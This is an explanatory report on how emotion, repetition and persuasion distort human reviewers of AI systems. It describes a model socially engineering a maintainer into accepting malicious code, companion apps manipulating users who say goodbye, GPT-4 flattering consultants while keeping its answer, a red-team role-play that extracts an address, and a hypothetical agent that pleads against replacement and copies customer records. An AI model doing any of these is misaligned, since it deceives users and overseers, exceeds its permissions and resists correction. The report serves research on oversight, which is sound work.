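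This defence fails when a developer treats an overall preference as evidence of something narrower, such as safety. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare AI models in conversation. Participants declared a tie only 10% of the time when asked for the overall winner, but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Many people evidently had a favourite without seeing any difference in safety, perhaps because an ordinary conversation reveals little about it. Their overall choice is therefore weak evidence of which model is safer.

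Preferences also varied with age, enough to substantially change some models' rankings. A developer who wants to reward the right amount of warmth therefore has to decide whose preferences to follow.

It isn't clear that warmth must make models less accurate or less safe. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask whether the harm comes from warmth itself or from the way researchers build the training data. They rewrite the user's side of the training conversations to be disagreeable and pair it with warm, calming replies. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

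Cheung and Yang report that ordinary warmth training makes models easier to manipulate into producing harmful content, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models. The two papers used different models and methods, so a developer who trains for warmth should probably test for both inaccuracy and manipulation.

### What developers do now

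Developers publish little about how they weigh preference ratings against other rewards. OpenAI's unusually informative account of the rollback describes a mix of signals covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's rules, and whether users like them. Such a mix limits the influence of tone only as long as the other signals carry enough weight, and OpenAI thinks they carried too little in April 2025.

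Some recent training combines people's votes with rubrics, which are lists of what a good output should contain. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on five million preference votes together with rewards based on rubrics. A rubric for written answers could reward accuracy separately, so that a pleasant tone couldn't earn those points, but tone could still influence the votes.

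Developers also use AI models as judges in place of human raters. Shapira and colleagues see feedback from explicit rules or AI judges as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry that a judge trained on human preferences may pass on the same biases. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, a family of openly available models. If GPT-4o's ratings favour emotional validation, Tulu 3 could have learned that tendency from them, without direct input from the human raters GPT-4o learned from. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose comparing Tulu 3 before and after preference training to look for signs of this.

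According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company publishes its ranking software and a fraction of its votes, so outsiders can repeat an analysis of tone on the public data. They can't do this with the ratings that developers keep private, which may have more influence on the models people use.

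## Red-teaming and content moderation: distress and repeated exposure

Preference raters mostly read ordinary answers, but red-teamers try to get the worst answers they can from a model and then judge how bad they are. Content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay on an online platform, have done similar work for longer, so much of the research on repeated exposure to disturbing material is about them. Most of this research is about whether the work harms the workers. Few studies have measured whether it also makes their judgments less accurate.

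### The red-teamer's cycle

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming as a cycle in which the red-teamer plays a malicious user, thinks through the harm such a person could do, documents the model's output, and starts again.

Suppose the electricity supplier wants to know whether its agent will reveal a customer's address. A red-teamer pretends to be a man looking for the wife who left him. After a dozen messages of charm and self-pity, the agent names the wife's street. The red-teamer scores the failure 4 out of 5 for severity, records how she got the answer, and starts again, posing as a debt collector.

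Feelings can affect each step. To play the husband well, she has to think as he does, and she may feel ashamed of how easily it comes. Pendse and colleagues cite actors who began to mistake a character's thoughts for their own. A red-teamer who can't bear the role may drop it early and record that the agent resisted, when two more messages would have made it comply. Writing about the husband in the third person might help, since practitioners in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) found that it gave them more psychological distance than speaking as the character.

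She has worked hard to get the answer she is judging, so she may want it to count as a failure. Or she may be so disgusted by the husband that she scores the agent on his cruelty instead of on what it revealed. To record the failure, she has to reread the worst passages, which may upset her again but also lets her check her score against the text.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured people's feelings before and after red-teaming. The 20 participants had studied at South Korean universities outside Seoul, whose graduates face widespread prejudice. Each spent about 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot express that prejudice. They rated how clearly each answer broke the rule, gave their reasons and marked the decisive passages. Of their 82 attempts, 52 counted as successful.

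Distress rose sharply (d of about 1.08, measured against the spread of individual changes). Negative feelings rose almost as much, while positive feelings stayed about the same. Five participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support, yet 14 said the session was too short. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers excluded applicants who showed certain signs of trauma, so the figures may not apply to red-teamers in general.

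Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people from the group under attack rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. They attribute the difference to expertise, because people who have lived with a stereotype recognise its subtler forms. A high score from an upset reviewer may therefore be more accurate, though Kim and colleagues didn't test whether distress changed the harm ratings.

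### How far the comparison with moderation holds

There is direct evidence that red-teaming and content moderation can both distress people. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators, mostly in Asia and Latin America. About 26% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 48.5% above that for probable depression. The researchers also interviewed 19 moderators in the US and compared them with 26 people who labelled data or did technical support. The moderators had much more severe PTSD symptoms (d = 1.50), although only one met the criteria for a diagnosis in the interview.

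The evidence on red-teamers comes mainly from interviews, press accounts and small studies like Kim's. Pendse and colleagues describe interviews in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, and in which those who were better at the job felt worse about themselves. But Pendse and colleagues also note that red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

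Pendse and colleagues argue by analogy that causing a model to produce harmful content is worse for people than only viewing it. They cite evidence that veterans who had killed had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Their closest evidence is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated woman. The participants showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real, and some stress even when she communicated only by text. This makes the argument plausible, but the participants weren't red-teaming a language model or rating its answers.

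The pace of the two jobs also differs. According to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds, sometimes thousands of times in a shift. Kim's participants made about four attempts each, with several exchanges per attempt. Findings about repetition therefore probably apply better to people who review transcripts or label harmful answers all day than to people who invent attacks. But red-teamers do repeat themselves. One of Kim's participants used role-play in five of eight attacks, changing only the character and setting.

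### Distress

Distress could raise or lower a harm rating. The research on mock jurors suggests that disgust makes people judge more harshly, so a red-teamer who feels sick might overrate a gruesome but useless answer. But a distressed reviewer may close a transcript early and miss the worst part.

Irritation can make people more lenient too. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a person who labelled tweets for misogynistic hate speech said that on some days they might feel annoyed at how sensitive everyone is and choose "non-hate speech". Another said they had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes during hate-speech work because it was so tiring. These self-reports don't show how often a mood changed a label.

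Studies of moderators rarely measure whether distress affects their decisions. Gauthier and colleagues measured PTSD, depression, physical symptoms and drinking, but not whether the moderators made correct decisions. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* tested blurred and greyscale pictures and asked participants about mistakes they thought they had made, but didn't report the answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculated how strained raters could bias a dataset, but assumed the effect of strain on their choices instead of measuring it.

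A manager can't reliably infer a moderator's strain from hours of exposure. In Gauthier's international sample, the number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content didn't significantly predict PTSD or depression symptoms, but distress about intrusive memories of the work did. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier surveys by other researchers, which found that moderators with more exposure were more distressed.

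Employers have good reason to reduce distress even if it never affects a rating. But a low distress score doesn't show that a reviewer is judging well, because people who have become numb to the material may feel fine.

### Numbing

In interviews for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material*, staff described strong reactions that faded with repeated exposure. One investigator had felt physically sick at first, but could now "happily eat sandwiches while doing it". Once they were used to the material, staff reacted strongly only to new kinds.

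If AI reviewers change in the same way, they will score familiar harms too low while still reacting to unusual ones. A reviewer might give a harm score of 3 to the hundredth answer they see that helps someone track a former partner, and a 4 to an answer that is bizarre but harmless.

Experiments have measured a change like this in moral judgements. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 people, who judged wrongdoing less severely after repeatedly reading the same description of it. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested whether the effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Over 15 days, they sent news headlines, including false reports of companies behaving badly, to the phones of 607 Americans. The next day, participants rated how unethical the behaviour was on a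 scale from 0 to 100.

Participants rated wrongdoing they had read about before as less unethical, on average, than wrongdoing that was new to them (79.40 versus 80.85). Ratings generally became more lenient with more repetitions. Participants also felt less angry about the repeated cases. Vanderbilt University (2023), where two of the researchers worked, reports that the less anger participants felt, the less unethical they judged the behaviour.

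The difference of about 1.4 points is reliable but tiny. The participants weren't professionals, and they read short headlines about corporate misconduct instead of graphic material. They also saw identical reports again, whereas a reviewer usually sees many different examples of the same kind of harm. Years of reviewing abuse might affect verdicts much more, or not at all, and neither experiment can show which.

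Numbing may sometimes make reviewers more accurate. A new reviewer may give an answer too high a harm score just because it is revolting. If the criterion is whether an answer would help someone plan violence, a reviewer who no longer notices the gore may judge the practical information better. A fall in a reviewer's harm scores shows that their standard has changed, but not whether the old or the new standard was right.

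### Growing belief in repeated claims

People tend to find a claim more believable if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The repetition that numbs a reviewer can also cause this effect, which doesn't depend on emotion.

How repeated exposure affects a harm rating depends on the claim. A reviewer who has read a hundred answers containing the same false health advice may begin to think it is partly true, and so rate the next one as less harmful. If the repeated claim is an accusation, such as that an agent deliberately overcharges customers, believing it more would make the reviewer more likely to find the agent at fault. Pillai's participants found repeated accounts of wrongdoing truer and the wrongdoing less unethical,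 so a reviewer might become more likely to say that a breach happened but give it a lower severity score.

The journalist Casey Newton reported in 2019 that some former moderators had come to doubt parts of Holocaust history after reviewing conspiracy theories. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether repeated exposure has this kind of effect on moderators.

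In the first experiment, 199 professional moderators, mostly in India and the Philippines, took part during their working day. They rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true and half false. After completing some questionnaires, they rated the accuracy of those 16 headlines and 32 new ones on a six-point scale.

The moderators judged 48.5% of the headlines they had already seen to be true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. The difference is 3.2 percentage points, and the paper's main figure of 7.1% is the relative increase. Repetition raised the average accuracy rating by 0.10 points for both true and false headlines. The moderators could still tell the two apart fairly well, rating true headlines 0.66 points higher than false ones.

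Lin and colleagues then tried a remedy on members of the public, 997 in India and 1,184 in the Philippines. Some rated the headlines for interest when they first saw them, as the moderators had, and the others rated them for accuracy. In the interest group, repeated false headlines scored 0.11 points higher than new ones in India and 0.12 points higher in the Philippines. In the accuracy group, repeated false headlines scored slightly lower than new ones.

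The researchers repeated this test with 239 moderators who hadn't taken part before. Those who rated interest first again found repeated false headlines more believable, by 0.09 points. Asking about accuracy first lowered the effect of repetition by 0.15 points, enough to remove it. This estimate is less precise, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.28. Another 50 moderators started but didn't finish, and the survey software didn't record which question they were given.

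Four of the paper's eight authors worked for TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed the moderators, and another worked for Google, whose platforms rely on moderation. TaskUs also helped design the experiments and recruited the moderators. Both companies would benefit from a cheap remedy. But the researchers registered their plans in advance and published their data, which makes it harder to report only convenient results.

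All these experiments measured belief in headlines minutes after people first saw them. The researchers didn't check whether moderators later left more false posts up. Lin and colleagues expect the effect to build up with repeated exposure, but they didn't follow anyone over weeks of work.

### What the wider research adds

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for signs of publication bias, they estimated an average effect of g = 0.37 (g is nearly the same as d except in very small samples). For news headlines it was only 0.17. The studies came overwhelmingly from Europe and North America, with just one from Asia, so Lin's samples help to show that the effect isn't limited to Western participants.

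The meta-analysis also supports asking about accuracy first. The average effect was 0.42 when people first did an unrelated task, such as rating interest, and 0.10 when they first judged whether the claims were true. The smaller effect could be due to chance. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found the same pattern for headlines, and *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) found it for advertising claims.

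The protection may not last, however. Ye and colleagues cite research in which it was gone after about two days. They also found no clear benefit from simply warning people that some statements might be false. A review team should therefore probably ask reviewers about accuracy whenever they encounter a factual claim, instead of relying on a reminder in the annual training.

The order of the questions may also matter. If a form first asks how offensive or engaging an answer is, the reviewer may read its claims much as Lin's participants did when they rated interest. Asking "Is this claim true?" first takes a few seconds. Nobody has tested this on people who rate AI answers, and it does not protect reviewers from numbing or distress.

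### Signs in the review log

Suppose the electricity supplier's reviewers rate severity from 1 to 5, and the supplier mixes test transcripts into their queue. Some contain a familiar fault, such as revealing an address, and others contain a fault the team has rarely seen. These invented averages show what numbing might look like:

| Who rated the test items | Familiar fault | Rare fault |
|---|---|---|
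| Regular reviewers, week 1 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Regular reviewers, week 12 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| New reviewers, week 12 | 3.8 | 3.9 |

The regular reviewers have become more lenient only about the fault they see every day, and people without that exposure haven't. If the new reviewers had also given the familiar fault 3.3, a change in the guidelines or training would be a more likely explanation. Standards outside the team can change as well. Participants in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* said they had to keep up with changing ideas of what counts as hate speech.

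Even the pattern in the table doesn't prove numbing. The regular reviewers may have learned that the supplier can usually limit the damage from a revealed address, in which case 3.3 is the better score. The size of the fall is also a reason for doubt, because half a point is more than eight times the difference Pillai and colleagues found, which would be about 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Either daily review numbs people far more than text messages do, or something else is contributing.

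The test items can also cause drift. A reviewer who gets the same transcript every month may remember their last score, or become more lenient about that transcript simply because it is familiar. It is safer to use several transcripts of equal severity and show each reviewer a different one each time. The team first has to confirm that the transcripts are equally severe, using raters who won't take part in the test.

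Faster decisions may be a sign of strain, because people who dislike the material may skim it, but reviewers also normally speed up with practice. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that people who labelled tweets got faster over roughly their first 25. Practice is the better explanation if a reviewer gets faster and still finds the faults in the test items. A faster reviewer who begins to miss faults near the end of long transcripts may be skimming, though a new quota could have the same effect.

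When a team changes the rating form, scores can shift in ways that look like changes in the reviewers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) randomly assigned people to five layouts of the same hate-speech task and found that the layout affected the models trained on their labels. A team should therefore record the date of every change to the form and compare only scores collected with the same version.

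Measures that protect reviewers can also change average severity scores. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests letting red-teamers opt out of topics, take breaks and choose subjects they can tolerate. If the people most upset by sexual violence stop reviewing it, the average score for that topic may fall even though no individual's scoring has changed. Tracking each reviewer's scores separately would reveal this, and would also show when one person's scores fall while a colleague's rise.

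## Reviewing models that persuade, befriend or plead

Repetition changes a reviewer's judgement slowly and unintentionally. Conversation with a model might change it faster, because the model's replies can include arguments for its answer, friendly talk or pleas not to be switched off. Most participants in experiments on these situations were members of the public. The study closest to a professional review involved business consultants who tried to check a model's advice.

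### Facts and feelings in AI persuasion

AI models can be more persuasive than expert debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had models and human experts hold text conversations with people recruited online, who rated their agreement with a UK policy before and after. The experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the debaters shifted opinion 8.3 percentage points towards their side, and the models shifted it 4.6 points further. The models also shifted opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

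In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the model Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average gift by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to one of the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years.

The researchers had told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and had told the models in the policy conversations to concentrate on information, so these results are not clear evidence of emotional skill, even where charity is involved. They chose that approach because of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments with almost 77,000 UK adults in which models received one of eight instructions at random. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for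 models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two approaches that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than that basic instruction: deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal experience, and moral reframing, which appeals to values the listener already holds.

The 2026 experiments also suggest that information gave the models their advantage. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to the debaters' message length and typing speed, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restriction also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, so information wasn't the only thing that changed. But people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell nearly twice as far. Human persuaders who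 said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested the question more directly in *Just the Facts* (2026), with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. A model that argued with evidence reduced their confidence in the theory by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. Other participants talked to a model that also called the theory false but was told to persuade without evidence or reasoning. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, often asking people to think of the victims of the events in question, and reduced confidence by only 3.8 points.

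A third version had instructions to inform people instead of persuading them. It gave about as much evidence as the first but made much less effort to build rapport, and it reduced belief by 11.6 points. The two versions are fairly closely matched apart from warmth, and reducing the warmth made no detectable difference. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so it could easily have missed a shift of 2 or 3 points caused by emotion.

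On this evidence, emotion isn't the main way that models change political opinions or conspiracy beliefs. A review team that watches only for moving prose could miss the more persuasive kind of answer. Suppose the electricity supplier asks its agent why it cancelled the widow's disconnection without approval. The agent replies with three dozen facts about winter deaths, the age of her boiler and the duty manager's workload. Even if every fact is true, none shows that the agent had approval, but a reviewer might still think it had a strong case.

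Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why the number of claims matters. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular listener, or people might take its length as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, the reviewer would be responding to an impression instead of weighing the facts, much as people do when they rely on the affect heuristic.

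Feeling informed is also a poor guide to whether the claims were true. In the same experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling informed as accurate ones were. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05). In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for or against conspiracy theories that 3,996 Americans were unsure about. The models could shift belief substantially in both directions, and people rated the models arguing for the conspiracy as more informative. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies.

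Facts may play a smaller part in persuasion when a person has to act as well as form an opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their earlier paper, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that information-dense conversations are less effective at getting people to act. Approving a payment or a release is an action, so the results on opinions may not predict how a model's arguments would affect approvals.

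### Why persuasion may work better in a review

Large effects in experiments don't necessarily appear in ordinary life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

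The researchers conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasive power found in studies hasn't yet shown up in the world.

Reviewers differ from most users because their employers pay them to read what the model writes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the conversations in their study lasted a median of 14 minutes, which would be hard to reproduce without paying people. A reviewer who asks an agent to justify itself is asking for an openly persuasive conversation. A reviewer who reads hundreds of slightly slanted answers is more like the people who used the covert chatbot. If the results carry over, the first reviewer is more likely to be swayed.

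The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading gives a reviewer little protection, because reviewers usually record their verdict minutes after the conversation, and nobody reopens it when their opinion later changes back.

Outside experiments, models have also tried to influence people who approve things. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that went beyond what it was allowed to do while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other things, it used social engineering, which means deceiving people rather than machines, to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Maintainers decide whether to accept code, much as reviewers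 decide whether to approve an agent's actions.

### The consultants who tried to check GPT-4

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* summarises a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and sorted the model's replies by the persuasive tactics they contained.

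Many of the consultants asked for clarification or questioned the model's reasoning, as a careful reviewer would. GPT-4 first responded with more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultants persisted, it apologised, praised them and assured them that it was being thorough, but kept its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to their working relationship.

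This behaviour differs from the sycophancy that preference ratings can encourage, because the model sounded as if it agreed with the consultants, but its answer still differed from theirs. A reader pleased by "You are correct in your assessment" may not notice that the recommendation hasn't changed. The model used facts first and appeals to feeling later, which also fits the experiments on persuasion.

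The consultants are more like professional reviewers than anyone else in this research. They had relevant expertise, a defined task and a reason to get the answer right. But the study mainly describes what GPT-4 did. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, thinks people are persuaded or worn down, but Walsh gives no figure for how often the consultants gave in. Walsh also doesn't say how often GPT-4 was wrong when it stood by its answer, which matters because a good adviser should defend a correct answer. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may respond to challenges differently.

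Some people avoid the problem by not arguing, but this may make them easier to persuade. In experiments that Tomaino (2026) describes in *From People to Prompts*, participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. All of them were talking to an AI model, but the researchers told some it was another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and were more persuaded. Many people apparently think an AI's position is fixed, so they see no point in trying to change it.

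This may not apply to factual questions. Costello and colleagues cite an experiment on conspiracy theories in which a model was about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. Reviewers also have a professional duty to look for objections, which might make up for a lack of interest in winning the argument.

Both lines of research are reasons to check a model's answers outside the conversation. A reviewer who doubts one of GPT-4's sales figures can look it up in the company's accounts instead of asking the model about it. It may also help to have one person talk to the model and another judge it, though only partly, because written arguments persuade people too. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, one tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

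### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai let people talk to an artificial friend or partner, and the companies that own these apps often earn more when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*.

The researchers tested six apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In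 other replies, the companion said it would suffer alone, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back.

A reviewer who read random conversations from such an app might rarely see any of this, because most people leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real chatbot conversations and found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the set. If 37% of farewells received a manipulative reply, only about 4% to 9% of conversations would contain one. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different apps, but it is a good reason to test farewells deliberately.

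The researchers tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a farewell and received either a plain goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a farewell and the reply, then said how likely they would be to criticise the app to others.

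| The companion's reply | Further messages people sent, on average | Readers' intention to criticise the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral reply | 0.23 | 35 |
| It has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 36 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 67 |
| It demands an answer | 1.46 | 52 |
| It says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 39 |
| It begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 62 |

The second column of figures suggests that people who review transcripts could miss effective manipulation. The people who only read the exchange were in a reviewer's position, and the tactic that kept users talking longest bothered them no more than a neutral reply did. The tactics that bothered them most were much less effective at keeping users talking. A reviewer who relies on discomfort to find manipulation would flag the imaginary grab but might miss "I want to say one more thing".

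However, when De Freitas and colleagues asked the readers directly about manipulation, the readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than the neutral reply. So ordinary people can recognise the curiosity tactic when asked the right question. A form that asks whether the AI tried to stop the user from leaving would probably catch more manipulative replies than one that asks whether anything was upsetting.

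The researchers found signs that curiosity and anger led people to continue, but no signs that guilt or enjoyment did. Many of those who replied were just being polite. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after the manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving, and roughly four in ten replied courteously. Someone who sees only how long users stayed might conclude that they were enjoying themselves.

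The participants reported their feelings after they had decided whether to stay, so the evidence about emotions is weaker than the evidence that the tactics worked. Guilt might also matter more to people who have talked to the same companion for months. In a third experiment, the curiosity tactic was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but both conversations were too short for much of a friendship to form.

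### Reviewers who get to know the model

Someone who tests the same model every day may grow fond of it. Kirk and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, show how this might happen in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They ran randomised trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used a model over a month. They adjusted the model's internal activity to compare different strengths of relationship-seeking behaviour.

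Moderately relationship-seeking models were the most appealing and produced the most attachment, so a reviewer is unlikely to get a warning as obvious as a declaration of love. A month of use had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health, although they showed signs of still wanting to use the models. People also came to see relationship-seeking models as relatively more like a friend than a tool, and their beliefs about AI consciousness in general had shifted by the end of the month.

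That last result could matter when a reviewer judges a model that claims to be suffering. Two reviewers with the same training might read the claim differently because one has spent a month with a friendlier model. But the participants were members of the public who chatted with a model and weren't asked to find faults, so the trials don't show whether attachment makes a reviewer more lenient. Attachment might even help, since someone who knows a model well may notice sooner when it behaves oddly.

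### The robot that didn't want to be switched off

For their 2018 study *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues had 85 people do tasks with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot chatted in a friendly way with some of them and was strictly businesslike with others. The experimenter then told them they could switch it off if they wanted to. For about half the participants, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

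Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 45%. People hesitated longest if the robot had been businesslike before it objected. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with the impression people had formed. If they are right, a plea from a businesslike accounts agent might affect a reviewer at least as much as one from a chatty companion.

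The experiment is weak evidence about safety decisions, mainly because leaving the robot on broke no rule and harmed nobody. A reviewer who knows that a faulty agent is overcharging customers, by contrast, has a strong reason to stop it. The experimenter had also given people a free choice, and some may have taken the plea as part of the game or worried about doing something wrong. Finally, the robot was in the room with them, while most reviewers see only text.

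Text can still cause discomfort, as it did in the simulated version of Milgram's experiment. But begging doesn't always work. Among the replies that De Freitas and colleagues tested, "Please don't leave, I need you!" produced the smallest increase in further messages, and some people mocked it. Irritated reviewers might judge a pleading model too harshly, so a team should check whether pleading makes reviews harsher as well as whether it makes them more lenient.

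### The dispute over AI welfare

A reviewer who feels sorry for a model may wonder whether the feeling is a mistake. AI companies disagree about this. *Can AI ‘feel’ pain?* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November 2026. The ban covers only extreme cases, not research, ordinary frustration or dark themes in fiction, so it shouldn't stop red-teamers from doing their job.

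Anthropic has said that it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. That uncertainty can be a reason to ban pointless cruelty toward models, since a ban would prevent real harm if they feel something and would barely inconvenience users if they don't. The argument is weaker for more burdensome precautions, such as refusing to retrain or switch off a model that objects.

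Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he has called protecting model welfare "very dangerous" because he thinks models that learn in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

Suleyman's claims about consciousness and control don't depend on each other. A model that feels nothing could still learn to resist being switched off if its training taught it that its interests deserve protection. And if a model did suffer, teaching it to value its own welfare might still make it harder to control. The claim about control is also easier to investigate. A developer could train two models identically, except for teaching one that its welfare matters, and compare how they respond to correction and shutdown, but no comparable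 test settles whether either model is conscious.

Anthropic's ban also restricts what users do to a model, while Suleyman's warning is about what developers teach it. A company could in principle forbid cruelty to its models without telling them in training that their welfare matters, though a model might still learn about the policy from public writing.

### Why a safety verdict can wait for neither side

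Suppose the electricity supplier wants to replace its agent, and a committee has to decide whether the new version makes fewer billing errors. The old agent learns of the plan and writes that it is afraid of ceasing to exist. It also copies a file of customer records to another server, which delays the replacement by a day.

The old agent's plea has no bearing on which version makes fewer errors, because its error rate is the same whether or not it can suffer. Copying the records is also a breach either way, because the customers' privacy doesn't depend on what the agent feels. A reviewer who agrees with Anthropic and one who agrees with Suleyman should therefore be able to give the same answers to both questions without changing their minds about consciousness.

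The plea may still be evidence about behaviour, like the distress Gemma expressed, so the reviewer should record it and look more closely at what the agent did next. Suleyman's worry about control is also relevant, but something in the log has to support it. A reviewer who shares that worry shouldn't raise the severity score just because the agent mentioned its feelings.

The agent's welfare becomes relevant when the supplier decides how to act on the verdict. The supplier might delete the old agent, retrain it or store a copy, and someone who thinks the agent could suffer may prefer to store it. This decision is separate from the verdict and has a different criterion, so the people making it can consider the agent's possible interests without changing the record of what it did.

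Asking separate questions on a form doesn't guarantee that reviewers will judge them separately, as the judges' rulings on the forged visa suggested. A reviewer who expects a serious breach to lead to deletion might hesitate to call it serious. No study has tested this with people who review AI systems, though it would be easy to do. Researchers could show all the reviewers the same log, telling half that a serious verdict means deletion and the other half that the supplier will store a copy.

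## Measuring how far emotion shifts a review team's verdicts

No published study appears to have tested professional AI reviewers with emotional and neutral versions of the same material, so a team that wants to know how far emotion affects its verdicts will probably have to measure the effect itself.

### What researchers have tested so far

Even simpler tests of reviewers are rare. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, discuss tests that plant faults in AI agents' work to see whether anyone catches them. Their employer, the safety organisation Apollo Research, has run such tests on the automated monitors that check agents at Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers know of no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

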